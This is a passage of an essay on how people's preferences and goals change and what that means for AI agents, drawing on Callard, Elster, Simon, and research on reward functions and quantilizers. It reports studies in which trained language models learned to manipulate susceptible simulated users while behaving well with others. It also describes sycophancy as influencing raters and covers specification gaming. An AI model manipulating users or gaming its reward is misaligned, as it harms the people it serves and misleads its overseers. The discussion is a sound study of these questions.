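In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard considers people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet have. For example, a student who finds classical music boring takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love it. She has some idea that the music is worth loving, but she can't fully say why, and she expects to understand her reasons better once she has succeeded. Stigler and Becker would describe the same student as investing in a skill. Callard thinks this description misses that the student is trying to change what she values.

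A system could play the student pop songs to serve her current tastes, or quartets to serve her future ones. She would probably want the quartets, but she may never develop a taste for them. If she is still bored after two years, it is unclear whether she has failed to learn to value quartets or found out that she doesn't care for them. An agent can't do the learning for her either, since on Callard's account the effort of learning to value something is her own work.

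In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster described how people can unconsciously adjust their preferences to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called these adaptive preferences. He contrasted them with character planning, in which people deliberately work on their own wants, for example by learning to enjoy a cheaper life.

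Suppose no medical school near the nurse would have accepted her at eighteen, and she came to think she had never wanted to be a doctor. An agent that serves her as she is now will never mention a new evening programme for nurses who want to qualify as doctors, while one that serves her eighteen-year-old self will keep raising an ambition she says she doesn't have. Elster's test was roughly whether the preference changes back when the option becomes available, which is a reason to mention the programme once. But not every adaptation is a loss. A runner who comes to love swimming after an injury has adapted to what she can do, and few people would want an agent to keep reminding her of marathons.

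### A reward function that moves

Engineers normally train a system on one fixed reward function. The system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and the function assigns a reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which the reward function can change. The model adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ (theta), which includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates things. Each θ has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>. An action can change θ as well as the world, so the same event may earn different rewards under the person's old and new reward functions.

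Suppose a recommender shows a user either a calm feed or a provocative one in each of three periods. At first she values the calm feed at 1 per period and the provocative feed at 0. One period of the provocative feed changes her preferences, and afterwards she values that feed at 3 per period.

If each period is scored by the values she holds at the time, the provocative feed earns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 and the calm feed earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so the system should change her. If every period is scored by her original values, the provocative feed earns 0 and the calm feed earns 3, so the system should leave her alone. Both calculations use the same facts about her, so collecting more data would not show which one to follow. Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous because no single course of action is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

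Making the system short-sighted can avoid this trouble, but it causes other problems. If the recommender looks only one period ahead, the calm feed wins by 1 to 0 and the user never changes. With two periods, the provocative feed wins by 3 to 2. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person gives enough extra reward per period in the long run, a system that scores each period by the person's goals at that time will change her whenever it plans far enough ahead. But a clickbait headline gets a click today and loses the reader's trust tomorrow, so a system has an incentive to avoid it only if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues say that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

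They compare eight objectives a designer might choose. The table applies each to the feed, assuming that without the recommender the user would see the calm feed and stay as she is, and that once she has changed, she values the calm feed at less than 3.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Choice in the feed example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Provocative, 6 to 3 | Rewards making people easier to please |
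| Final reward | The user's at the end, for all periods | Provocative, 9 to 3 | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Calm, 3 to 0 | Can lock in old goals |
| Natural shifts | The user's as she would have developed without the system | Calm | Gives up on improving on that development |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, but the system may not alter her development | Calm | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
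| Myopic reward | The user's at each moment, one period at a time | Calm | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | That of a self the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Somebody has to justify the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | Calm | Often allows only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, requires that every possible self judge the system at least as good as having no system. Among the policies that meet this requirement, it selects one that can't be improved for one self without making another worse off.

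Most of the objectives select the calm feed, but the same numbers also fit Callard's music student. If pop songs take the place of the calm feed and string quartets the place of the provocative one, she enjoys pop at 1, gets nothing from her first term of quartets, and later loves them at 3. The objectives that protected the first user from provocation would now keep the student away from the music she hopes to love. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. A designer can therefore use the model to see what each choice implies, but not to determine which is right.

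Scoring by the original self has another problem, which they illustrate with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his AI assistant encourages him, he will become one and hate it. An assistant designed to satisfy his original goal will encourage him anyway and keep him writing poetry, however miserable he is. The original goal may also be a bad one to preserve. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when designers record his preferences, a system that serves those preferences should keep showing him conspiracy theories and draw him back if he begins to doubt them. Asking for his preferences again each year won't necessarily help, because the system will have spent the year reinforcing the old ones.

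Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods already make this choice implicitly. Training recommenders to maximise clicks over time resembles optimising the real-time objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training chatbots on ratings resembles optimising the final-reward objective, because raters judge a response after it has affected them. On this reading, sycophancy is a way of influencing raters before they give their ratings.

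Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Designers must either limit a system to what every possible self would accept, which favours inaction, or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. The examples are deliberately small and assume that the system knows exactly how people change, so the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge. Carroll and colleagues point out that real systems would have to learn how people change. They also note that people help friends whose goals are changing without any theory of the best way to do it. An acceptable assistant might therefore be possible even if an optimal one isn't.

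### Evidence from feeds and chatbots

A system whose training rewards it for changing people may still fail to change them. The best-known field experiments on social media feeds found little effect on political attitudes. During the 2020 American election campaign, researchers including Andrew Guess gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent less time on the platforms, but the change did not significantly affect how polarised their political attitudes were.

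A smaller intervention aimed at particular posts did have an effect. In a 2025 experiment on X, formerly Twitter, Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors used a browser extension to move posts expressing hostility to the other party up or down in people's feeds. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel slightly warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel slightly colder. This fits Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people more tweets that made them feel worse about the other side.

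The results don't contradict each other, because a chronological feed can contain plenty of hostile posts, so switching to it is a weak way of removing them. The null result is evidence against the idea that a ranking algorithm can easily change adults' politics in a few months. It is weaker evidence about what years of use might do, or about people's tastes in music or clothes, which they probably defend less firmly than their party.

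Laboratory work shows that training a system on approval can teach it to target particular users. In 2024 Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and co-authors trained language models on feedback from simulated users, a few of whom were susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to recognise and manipulate the susceptible users while behaving acceptably with the rest. An average over all users could easily miss this. Those models are now old, and other language models played the users, so the experiment shows what the training can produce, not how real people respond.

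The largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for three risks: that users would come to believe false things, hand over their moral judgments to the chatbot, or let it make decisions and write messages that ought to express their own values. They call this disempowerment potential because a transcript can show that a user asked the chatbot whether to leave her husband, but not what she valued beforehand.

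Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe risks were less common, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false belief.

Rates were much higher where people talked about their own lives. Counting both moderate and severe cases, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one of the risks, as did about 5% of those about health or society. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. In the severe cases, users often asked for a verdict on a partner or the exact wording of a message, and some returned repeatedly for the next instruction.

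The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found users acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users whose delegated actions went against their values in 0.018%. Some who had sent messages the chatbot drafted regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment. They regard all these figures as lower bounds, since users who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

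Regret is a particularly poor way to detect preference shifts. Someone who regrets a message still holds the values it went against. If a chatbot had changed her values, she would probably look back on the message with approval, and the researchers would find nothing wrong. They therefore can't tell from their study whether chatbots change what people value. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's values before they start using a chatbot, follow them for months, and compare them with similar people who don't use one.

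User ratings show a pattern similar to the OpenAI episode. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations in which the user had already adopted a false belief also rated above average, while those with signs of regretted actions or judgments rated well below average. People may therefore approve of being misled as long as they don't notice it. People with personal problems may also be more grateful for any attention, which would be a more innocent explanation for the high ratings.

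The share of risky conversations in this second set rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise may reflect changes in the models, in who leaves ratings, or in how readily people confide in a chatbot. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these possible causes.

They also tested a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead a chatbot to take over. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often disempowering answers appeared. That is better than raw ratings would suggest, but this training signal still offered little protection.

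### Teaching and manipulation

Few people object to influence in itself. Good teachers get their pupils to care about things they had never heard of, and people go to therapists to change. A rule against ever changing people's preferences would prohibit useful systems along with harmful ones, so designers need a way to tell them apart.

Stigler and Becker concluded that any line between informing and persuading has to depend on a message's purpose or effect, because its content is not enough to separate the two. They pointed out that a true statement can be highly persuasive, such as an offer to sell a genuine dollar bill for ten cents. Even an absurd boast can contain a fact. A company's claim that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with its machine gun includes the information that machine guns did not exist in 1814.

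Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, look instead at what people think about their own wants. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. People also care how they come to want things. Someone may be glad she now follows politics but still object that a feed designed to make her angry led her to it. An influence can therefore be wrong even if the person approves of the wants it leaves her with.

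Franklin and colleagues collect several tests for judging how a preference is changed. According to the philosopher Ben Colburn, hidden influence undermines people's autonomy because it leaves them unable to understand why they have a preference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. The economist Richard Thaler asks whose interests the influence serves. A music teacher who explains what to listen for, lets her students disagree and tries to benefit them passes all three tests. A feed fails them all if it secretly selects whatever makes a user angriest to keep her online.

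Between these extremes the tests are harder to use. If Nisbett and Wilson were even partly right, people seldom understand where their preferences come from, yet nobody thinks that a taste for one's grandmother's cooking is illegitimate for that reason. Colburn's test would be more workable if the criterion were whether people keep a preference after its origin is explained to them. A platform could tell users how it had selected their posts and see whether they still wanted the same feed. The interests test also has gaps. Influence can benefit the influencer and still be legitimate, as when a teacher works for her salary or a company profits from helping people to give up smoking. And a system designed to serve only the user's interests can still push an idea of a good life on her that is not her own.

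Another possibility is to rely on endorsement, a person's considered approval of a want or a choice. Later endorsement alone is too weak, because successful manipulation can produce it. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, is grateful to whoever convinced him. Requiring endorsement beforehand rules out Bob's case and permits that of Callard's student, who asked to change. But it also rules out teaching music to pupils who never wanted to study it and are glad twenty years later that they had to. Most societies accept that parents and schools may act without a child's prior endorsement. A commercial system has a much weaker claim to that authority over adults, and it can easily ask them first.

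Even with prior consent, people can disagree about how an agent should behave. In the classification used by Sharma and colleagues, the ideal chatbot helps users clarify their own values and doesn't act as a judge. This is sensible when a woman asks whether she should want children, but looks less sensible when she asks whether it is acceptable for her husband to take her wages and read her messages. A direct answer to the second question may do more for her independence than questions about her values. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not always harmful, and compare the chatbot to a doctor, whose patients depend on his judgment but whose profession requires him to respect theirs.

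An AI agent might arrange for a nurse to spend six months in a vaccination programme because she asked for help finding out whether public health would suit her. It might instead do so because its training rewarded high satisfaction scores, and nurses who take the placement tend to become easier to please. She could end up equally happy in both cases, with the same new ambition. To tell the cases apart, somebody would have to examine what the company trained the agent to maximise and what the agent told her when it suggested the placement.

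## Whether a human goal can be satisfied

The fixed-goal model assumes that at some point the nurse's goal is met and her agent can stop. A utility function doesn't define such a point, because it ranks outcomes without marking any as enough. The best-known theory of "enough" comes from the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who doubted that people maximise anything when a choice is complicated.

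### Good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that economic theory makes severe demands on people. To maximise, they would need a pay-off for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those pay-offs and usually a set of probabilities. He knew of no evidence that people do such calculations in complicated situations, or that they could. He proposed a procedure that they could manage:

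1. Sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones. Someone selling a house might set the boundary at 15,000 dollars. This boundary is the aspiration level.
2. Examine the options one at a time, checking whether everything that might result from an option is satisfactory.
3. Take the first option that passes.
4. Adjust the aspiration level over a series of choices. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find.

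One objection is that any sensible seller would rather have 25,000 dollars than 16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers for a house often arrive one by one, and the seller has to answer each before seeing the next. Classing prices as only satisfactory or unsatisfactory may also be a close enough approximation if extra money matters less to the seller as the price rises.

The procedure can save a lot of work. Simon tried a version of it on two chess positions, looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one. Each position allowed roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations sixteen moves ahead, but he needed to examine fewer than 100.

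He also extended it to choices that involve several considerations, such as a job's salary, climate and prestige. The person sets a minimum for each and accepts a job that meets them all. The nurse could ask for at least 60,000 dollars a year and at most half an hour's travel each way, and she wouldn't need to tell her agent that an hour of her time is worth 36 dollars. This also suits people with gaps in their preferences, since they don't have to trade one consideration against another. But the agent would turn down a job 31 minutes away that paid 90,000 dollars, even though she might have loved it.

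Someone's aspiration level can fall even if they want as much as before. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day for three days, equally likely to be 12,000, 15,000 or 18,000 dollars, and must accept whatever comes on the third day. The last offer is worth 15,000 on average, so on the second day she should refuse anything lower. If she does, she can expect 16,000 on average from the last two days, because the second offer will bring her 18,000, 15,000 or a wait worth 15,000. On the first day she should therefore hold out for at least 16,000. Her acceptance price falls every day, although she likes money as much as ever. In an appendix, Simon derives the general rule that each day's price equals what the seller can expect by waiting. Real sellers rarely know the odds, so he expected them to start high and adjust the price as offers come in.

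A goal defined in this way can be met. Once the owner has sold her house for 15,500 dollars, her agent can stop. But if she sells houses for a living, an easy sale this month will raise the price she holds out for next month.

Simon's theory doesn't explain why people have the aspiration levels they do, as Jon Elster complained. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson, 2005) offers an explanation in which people have ordinary preferences but notice fewer of them when there are more options to compare. Someone choosing among four flats, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to her, may notice only that the first is the worst, and accept any of the others. If the landlord withdraws the worst flat, the remaining three are easier to compare, and she accepts only the best.

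If Tyson is right about the woman choosing a flat, her standard reflects how hard it was for her to compare flats. An automated agent that can compare ten thousand flats in a second should then ignore the standard and find her the best one. But she may just want a dry flat near work and no further thought about flats, and then the agent should keep to her standard. Her original choice doesn't show which explanation is true.

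### Standards that move

Income is a convenient test of whether standards move, because people earn it for decades and can tell a researcher how much would be enough. Stutzer (2003), in *The Role of Income Aspirations in Individual Happiness*, used interviews from the early 1990s in which more than 6,000 Swiss residents rated their satisfaction with life from 1 to 10 and named the monthly household income they would consider sufficient. People with higher incomes named higher figures, and so did people in richer communities, particularly those who had contact with other community members.

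People who thought they needed a higher income tended to be less satisfied. An entry in the World Database of Happiness, *Study Stutzer (2004)*, gives a coefficient of −0.38 on the natural logarithm of the income people consider sufficient, controlling for actual income and household size, among other things. So if two otherwise similar people have the same income, but one thinks they need twice as much as the other does, that person's satisfaction is about 0.26 points lower (0.38 × ln 2), which is a small difference for a doubling. The difference shrinks to about 0.15 points in an analysis restricted to people who scored above 4.

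Unhappy people may also come to feel that they need more, which would produce the same correlation. Stutzer tried to allow for this with a second method of estimation, and the basic result held. The income figures are a bigger problem for Simon's theory. The average household had 5,653 francs a month and considered 4,422 sufficient. Typical households already had enough by their own standard, yet presumably few would have refused a pay rise. Stutzer concedes that the question may not capture people's aspirations exactly, but needs only a measure that rises and falls with them.

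Richard Easterlin had earlier used rising aspirations to explain why countries did not seem to become happier as they grew richer, even though richer people report being happier than poorer people in the same country. Other economists, including Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, dispute the claim that countries do not become happier as they grow richer.

Some psychologists have gone further than Easterlin. *Reactions to macro-level shocks and re-examination of adaptation theory using Big Data* describes the theory that everyone has a happiness "set point" and inevitably returns to it after good or bad events. David Lykken and Auke Tellegen concluded that this adaptation is quick and complete. If that theory is right, nothing an agent delivered could make its owner happier for long.

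Marriage fits the theory quite well. Richard Lucas and his colleagues used German and British surveys that had measured people's satisfaction before and after they married. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness*, satisfaction peaked around the wedding and on average returned to its earlier level within a couple of years.

Unemployment does not fit well with the idea that people adapt to their circumstances. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008) found little evidence in German data that men adapt to being unemployed. *A Summary of Current Findings on Quality of Life Domains* cites research in which unemployment still reduced well-being after five years. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes work by Ed Diener and co-authors reporting that people with severe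 disabilities also often fail to adapt fully, even after many years.

Findings conflict on whether people adapt to divorce. Clark and colleagues found that they do, but a meta-analysis cited in *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* found lasting declines in well-being after divorce, the loss of a spouse and unemployment. The meta-analysis also found that the gains from marriage and childbirth did not last.

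*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) combined data from 65,911 people and found that the effects of an event don't depend on whether people generally consider it desirable. This counts against the idea that good things fade and bad things don't. The paper also found that most events affect how people judge their lives more strongly and consistently than how they feel. An agent that tracked its owner's mood could therefore miss much of an event's effect on her.

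Life events often have small average effects on life satisfaction. *Do stressful life events impact long-term well-being?* compared people who had been through an event with similar people who had not, in 2018 and 2019. Job loss accounted for about 0.9% of the variation in life satisfaction, traumatic events involving other people for 1.1%, and the birth of a child, which went with higher satisfaction, for 0.6%. The gaps didn't change significantly between the two years. But an event with a small average effect can still affect some people greatly. *Predicting wellbeing over one year using sociodemographic factors, personality, health behaviours, cognition* cites a meta-analysis in which only some people adapted to their new circumstances.

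None of these studies shows that people's goals go unmet. A man who wanted to marry his girlfriend has met that goal once he marries her, even if two years later he is no happier than before. He may also have the endless demand for new experiences that Zuckerberg describes, without wanting to marry someone else. An agent that treated his satisfaction score as the goal would conclude that the marriage no longer met his goal.

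### Aims with no end state

Being married, unlike getting married, is ongoing, so an agent can't complete it. A thermostat might be a better model for aims of this kind. It acts only when the temperature leaves a set range, so its task never ends, but it doesn't make the room as hot as possible either. A system might likewise look after open-ended aims by keeping a few measurements within bounds.

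The British lawyer and administrator Geoffrey Vickers thought that much of human life is more like this than like the pursuit of goals. In *The Art of Judgment* (1965), he argued that policy-makers mainly maintain relationships over time. He was thinking mostly of public institutions, whose problems often have no stopping point, but the distinction also applies to individuals. The nurse can reach the goal of getting a job, but she then has to keep it, get on with her colleagues and live within her salary for as long as she works there.

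A system that delivers only the contract stops too early. Bounds would work much better. The nurse's agent could warn her when her savings fall below 2,000 dollars or when she has more than two night shifts in a week. But Vickers also stressed that people revise their standards as they judge what is happening and what matters about it, which he called appreciation. If her mother falls ill, the nurse may decide that even one night shift a week is too many. A thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees but can't detect that somebody in it has a fever and needs a different temperature. Bounds can serve her between revisions, as long as somebody notices when one is due.

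In *Midlife* (2017), the philosopher Kieran Setiya borrows the linguists' terms "telic" and "atelic" to distinguish activities that have an end state from those that don't. Walking home is telic, because it is complete when you arrive. Going for a walk and spending time with friends are atelic, because you can stop doing them but not complete them. Setiya thinks that people who care only about telic activities undermine themselves, since each success ends something that gave their life meaning. An agent that finished their projects faster would end these sources of meaning sooner.

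An agent could try to keep up a friendship for its user by remembering birthdays, asking after the friend's children and answering every message within the hour. The friend would then see every sign of the user's attention without having it. A limit on the time between meetings, say three weeks, is more useful, because many friendships lapse through neglect. But two people who meet every three weeks out of duty would also meet that limit.

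A reward function can still represent atelic activities, which have no end point, because it doesn't need an end state. It could award a point for each evening spent with friends, indefinitely. Such activities count against the idea that every goal can be finished, but not against reward functions in general. A maximiser rewarded this way would fill every evening of the week, but an upper bound would prevent that.

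People can reach some states only while aiming at something else. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster called these states "essentially by-products". Someone who is trying to be spontaneous isn't being spontaneous, so a scheduled reminder to be spontaneous would fail. Insomniacs can similarly keep themselves awake by trying to sleep.

Yet other people can sometimes produce in us what we can't produce in ourselves, as when a friend makes us laugh. An automated system might be able to do the same. It could arrange for two lonely neighbours to run into each other at the market, where they might have a spontaneous conversation that neither could have planned. But this might work only if the neighbours don't know about the arrangement, and Colburn's test of autonomy was meant to exclude hidden influence.

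Trying to keep a state such as sleep within bounds can backfire if the person sees the measurements. In 2017 Kelly Baron and colleagues described a few patients whose insomnia seemed to be getting worse because they worried about their sleep-tracker scores. Regulating the conditions for sleep is safer. A thermostat that keeps the bedroom cool, for example, can help people sleep without giving them a target to aim for.

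In games, a system can deliver exactly what the player is trying to achieve and still spoil the game. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but doesn't want a robot to carry it there. C. Thi Nguyen adds in *Games* (2020) that many people are "striving players", who adopt the goal of winning because they want the struggle. A striving player may stop caring about the result once the game ends, unlike Callard's music student, who hopes to keep the value she is acquiring.

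A system watching a striving player at chess would correctly infer that she was trying to win, but if it told her the best moves, she would win without really playing. A keep-within-bounds objective works well for setting difficulty, since an online chess site can match her with opponents she beats about half the time. But a program that secretly played badly whenever she fell behind could produce the same win rate. She wants the result to depend on her own moves, which her win rate doesn't measure.

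### Systems that aim for enough

AI researchers became interested in limited objectives because a reward function can differ from a person's goals, as Wiener warned, and the action with the highest score may exploit that difference. For instance, a system told to make money on the stock market might cause a crash in the process.

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed a design called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that designers have some reason to trust, such as the actions people usually take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top n%, where the designer chooses n.

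Suppose an agent has to cut a household's heating bill and has a list of 1,000 plans that people have used, all equally common. One plan looks best, but it lets the pipes freeze and causes $5,000 of damage that the agent's score leaves out. The savings below are invented.

| Rule | Chance of frozen pipes | Average saving | Average damage | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people at random | 1 in 1,000 | $100 | $5 | $95 |
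| Pick from the top 10% | 1 in 100 | $300 | $50 | $250 |
| Pick from the top 1% | 1 in 10 | $400 | $500 | −$100 |
| Maximise | Certain | $600 | $5,000 | −$4,400 |

Taylor proved the general version of this pattern. A quantilizer that uses the top 10% can't choose any action more than 10 times as often as the trusted distribution does, so its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the distribution. With the top 1%, both limits rise to 100 times.

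MIRI considers quantilizing an improvement on plain satisficing. A system that only has to reach some level of expected utility could build a second system that maximises it. A quantilizer is unlikely to build such a system if people hardly ever do.

The guarantee weakens when the agent chooses repeatedly, and MIRI lists repeated games among the situations that ordinary quantilizers handle badly. If the heating agent picked a new plan from the top 10% every day, the pipes would have about a 97% chance of freezing at least once in a year, compared with about 31% if it copied people's plans at random.

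*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization's guarantee also depends on what the score leaves out. The guarantee is useful if the omitted considerations can make an action much worse than its score but only slightly better. If they can make it much better but only slightly worse, copying people or maximising the score has the better guarantee. If they can make it better or worse without limit, only copying people has a guarantee.

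Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks and games. In one, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its score measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned over and fell. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three tests. The most selective quantilizer also clearly did better at hopping than a system that copied human players. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than copying in the other two tests, including video pinball, the only test in which the theory offered a guarantee.

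Choosing randomly among good options also has a drawback. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how strongly a system optimises would restrict its planning everywhere, even where there was no danger, and that the method is probably not worth the loss of performance.

A quantilizer still has a utility function and prefers higher scores. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that more is better. The user chooses several measurements and states which combinations of expected totals are acceptable. In the paper's example, a shopper wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The agent doesn't need an exchange rate between apples and oranges, and it has no reason to buy an eleventh piece.

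The selection rule is fairly simple when there is only one measurement. Suppose a household wants to save between 180 and 220 dollars this month. The agent first picks a plan on other grounds, such as how little it disrupts the household. If that plan would save 240 dollars, the agent looks for a second plan that would save too little, say 140 dollars, and chooses between them at random. It gives the first plan the highest probability that keeps the expected saving within the range, which here is 80%, because 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 140 = 220.

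The average is now within the range, but the household will save either 240 or 140 dollars. If it needs 180 dollars for the rent, it has a one in five chance of falling short. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total less variable. Their method also allows limits on the probability of an event, so the household could require at least a 95% chance of affording the rent.

This is close to a thermostat with several dials, and it would suit the nurse's savings and night shifts. The mathematics applies only to tasks that eventually end, so a friendship would have to be treated as a series of separate tasks. Dima and colleagues guarantee the result only if the acceptable range is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

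Both designs make extreme actions less likely, but they leave people to decide what counts as enough. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) treats the quantilizer's threshold as given and leaves open when an agent could set its own. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a big heap that contains one rotten apple, and asks where trusted distributions come from. If the heating agent had learned from households that often let their pipes freeze, a much larger share of the actions it picked from would have been bad.

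A personal agent would naturally take its standard from its owner. But if the nurse sets her minimum salary only once, it may be out of date by the time she next changes jobs. If the agent instead follows Simon's rule and lowers the minimum after each failed search, then in a town with few vacancies it will gradually accept worse jobs for her, whether or not she has come to think them good enough. And if the company that provides the agent earns a fee for every placement, the company can most easily meet her standard by persuading her to lower it.

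## Signals, images and meaning

To persuade the nurse to lower her standard, the company would have to tell her something. It could then count how many more jobs she accepted, but the count wouldn't show why. Researchers disagree about what people respond to when they receive a message, price or offer. The answer affects how much a system can learn from the events it records.

### A request at seven in the evening

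Suppose the clinic texts the nurse at seven in the evening, asking her to cover a shift that night for a 50-dollar bonus.

On the signal account, the text is a stimulus and her answer is a response. If she has accepted 30% of such requests without a bonus and 60% with one, a system can predict her next answer without knowing what happens in her mind between the two. Behaviourist psychologists worked in roughly this way, and much online advertising still works this way.

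Kenneth Boulding, an English-born economist, argued in *The Image* (1956) that people's behaviour depends on an inner picture of the world. He defined the meaning of a message as the change it makes to that picture. Most messages leave it unchanged, some add a detail, and a few reorganise it. If the nurse thinks the clinic texts only in emergencies, she takes a text to mean that a colleague is ill. If she learns that the manager leaves the rota short to save money, she may refuse the next text, even with the same wording and bonus, and her past answers would give no warning of this.

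A third account concerns what an act, object or message means to a person, given their reasons, relationships and context. Two nurses who agree on every fact about the rota might still disagree about whether covering the shift means helping a friend or giving in to a bully.

The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer wrote in *An Essay on Man* (1944) that signals belong to the physical world and symbols to the human world of meaning. A dog can learn that a bell comes before dinner. Cassirer contrasted this with the experience of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind. As a child, she had learned to spell a few words with her fingers. Then, at a water pump, she grasped that "water" was the name of what was running over her hand, and that everything had a name. She could then use words to think about things as well as to ask for them.

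The American sociologist Herbert Blumer argued in *Symbolic Interactionism* (1969) that people act towards things according to what those things mean to them. He added that people get these meanings from dealing with each other and revise them as they interpret a situation. A tree, he observed, is a different object to a botanist, a lumberman, a poet and a gardener. A camera image could be enough to identify the tree's species, but not to predict which of the four would object to felling it.

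In *Acts of Meaning* (1990), the psychologist Jerome Bruner complained that cognitive science, which he had helped found, had turned from meaning to information under the influence of computing. He and his colleagues had wanted to bring meaning back into psychology after behaviourism. In the engineer's sense, information measures how far a message narrows down the possibilities, whatever the message is about. If yes and no are equally likely, a yes to a marriage proposal and a yes to a second cup of coffee each carry one bit.

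These accounts overlap. Boulding included people's values in the image, and a behaviourist can treat the whole context as part of the stimulus. In practice, the accounts differ in how much a system would have to know about the nurse to predict what the bonus will do.

### Wants that people judge

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argued in "What Is Human Agency?" (1977) that people judge their wants as well as having them. Sometimes they judge only whether those wants are compatible, which Taylor called weak evaluation. For example, a hungry man who also wants to swim may swim first because the pool is about to close. If it stayed open later, the two wants would not conflict.

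In strong evaluation, a person judges a want itself as worthy or base. Suppose the nurse knows an embarrassing story about a colleague who got the promotion she wanted. She would enjoy telling it, but keeps quiet because telling it would be spiteful. No change in her practical circumstances would resolve this conflict, and she doesn't regard the missed pleasure as a loss she should make up for elsewhere.

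Suppose she types the story into her phone three times and deletes it each time. A system that measured wants by their strength would detect a strong one and might offer to finish the message.

A decision theorist can reply that a utility function represents the nurse's overall preference for silence, not the strength of an urge. This is a good defence of the theory, and it leaves Taylor's point as an objection mainly to systems that infer goals from impulses. But Taylor also thought that people's evaluations depend on how they describe a situation. If a friend convinces the nurse that her silence about a different colleague, who bullies trainees, is cowardice and not loyalty, her ranking will reverse even though her options are the same. A utility function can record the reversal afterwards, but to anticipate it, a system would need to know whether she saw her silence as loyalty or cowardice.

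Strong evaluations can be mistaken, too. A man who thinks dancing is beneath him may just be repeating his father's opinions. An agent that always sided with his considered judgment might keep him from something he would love.

### What counts as relevant

A system that has every fact about a situation still has to select the ones that matter. Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people do this by being involved in the situation, and that rules can't replace this involvement because each rule needs another rule to determine when it applies. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its past races and its jockey, but in a particular race the decisive fact may be that the horse is allergic to goldenrod or that the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. The designers of the nurse's agent likewise recorded the time and price of her taxi rides but left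 out the lighting at the bus stop.

The American writer Stephen Talbott thinks the problem is more fundamental than missing facts. *The Future Does Not Compute* (Talbott, 1995) describes computers as tools of the past. They can predict a lunar eclipse in 2053 because the eclipse is already implicit in how the planets moved long ago. A careers program could match a person's skills and tastes with those of people who succeed in each job, but the match would describe who the person has been. Talbott thinks the real question is what someone chooses to become "despite what you are now".

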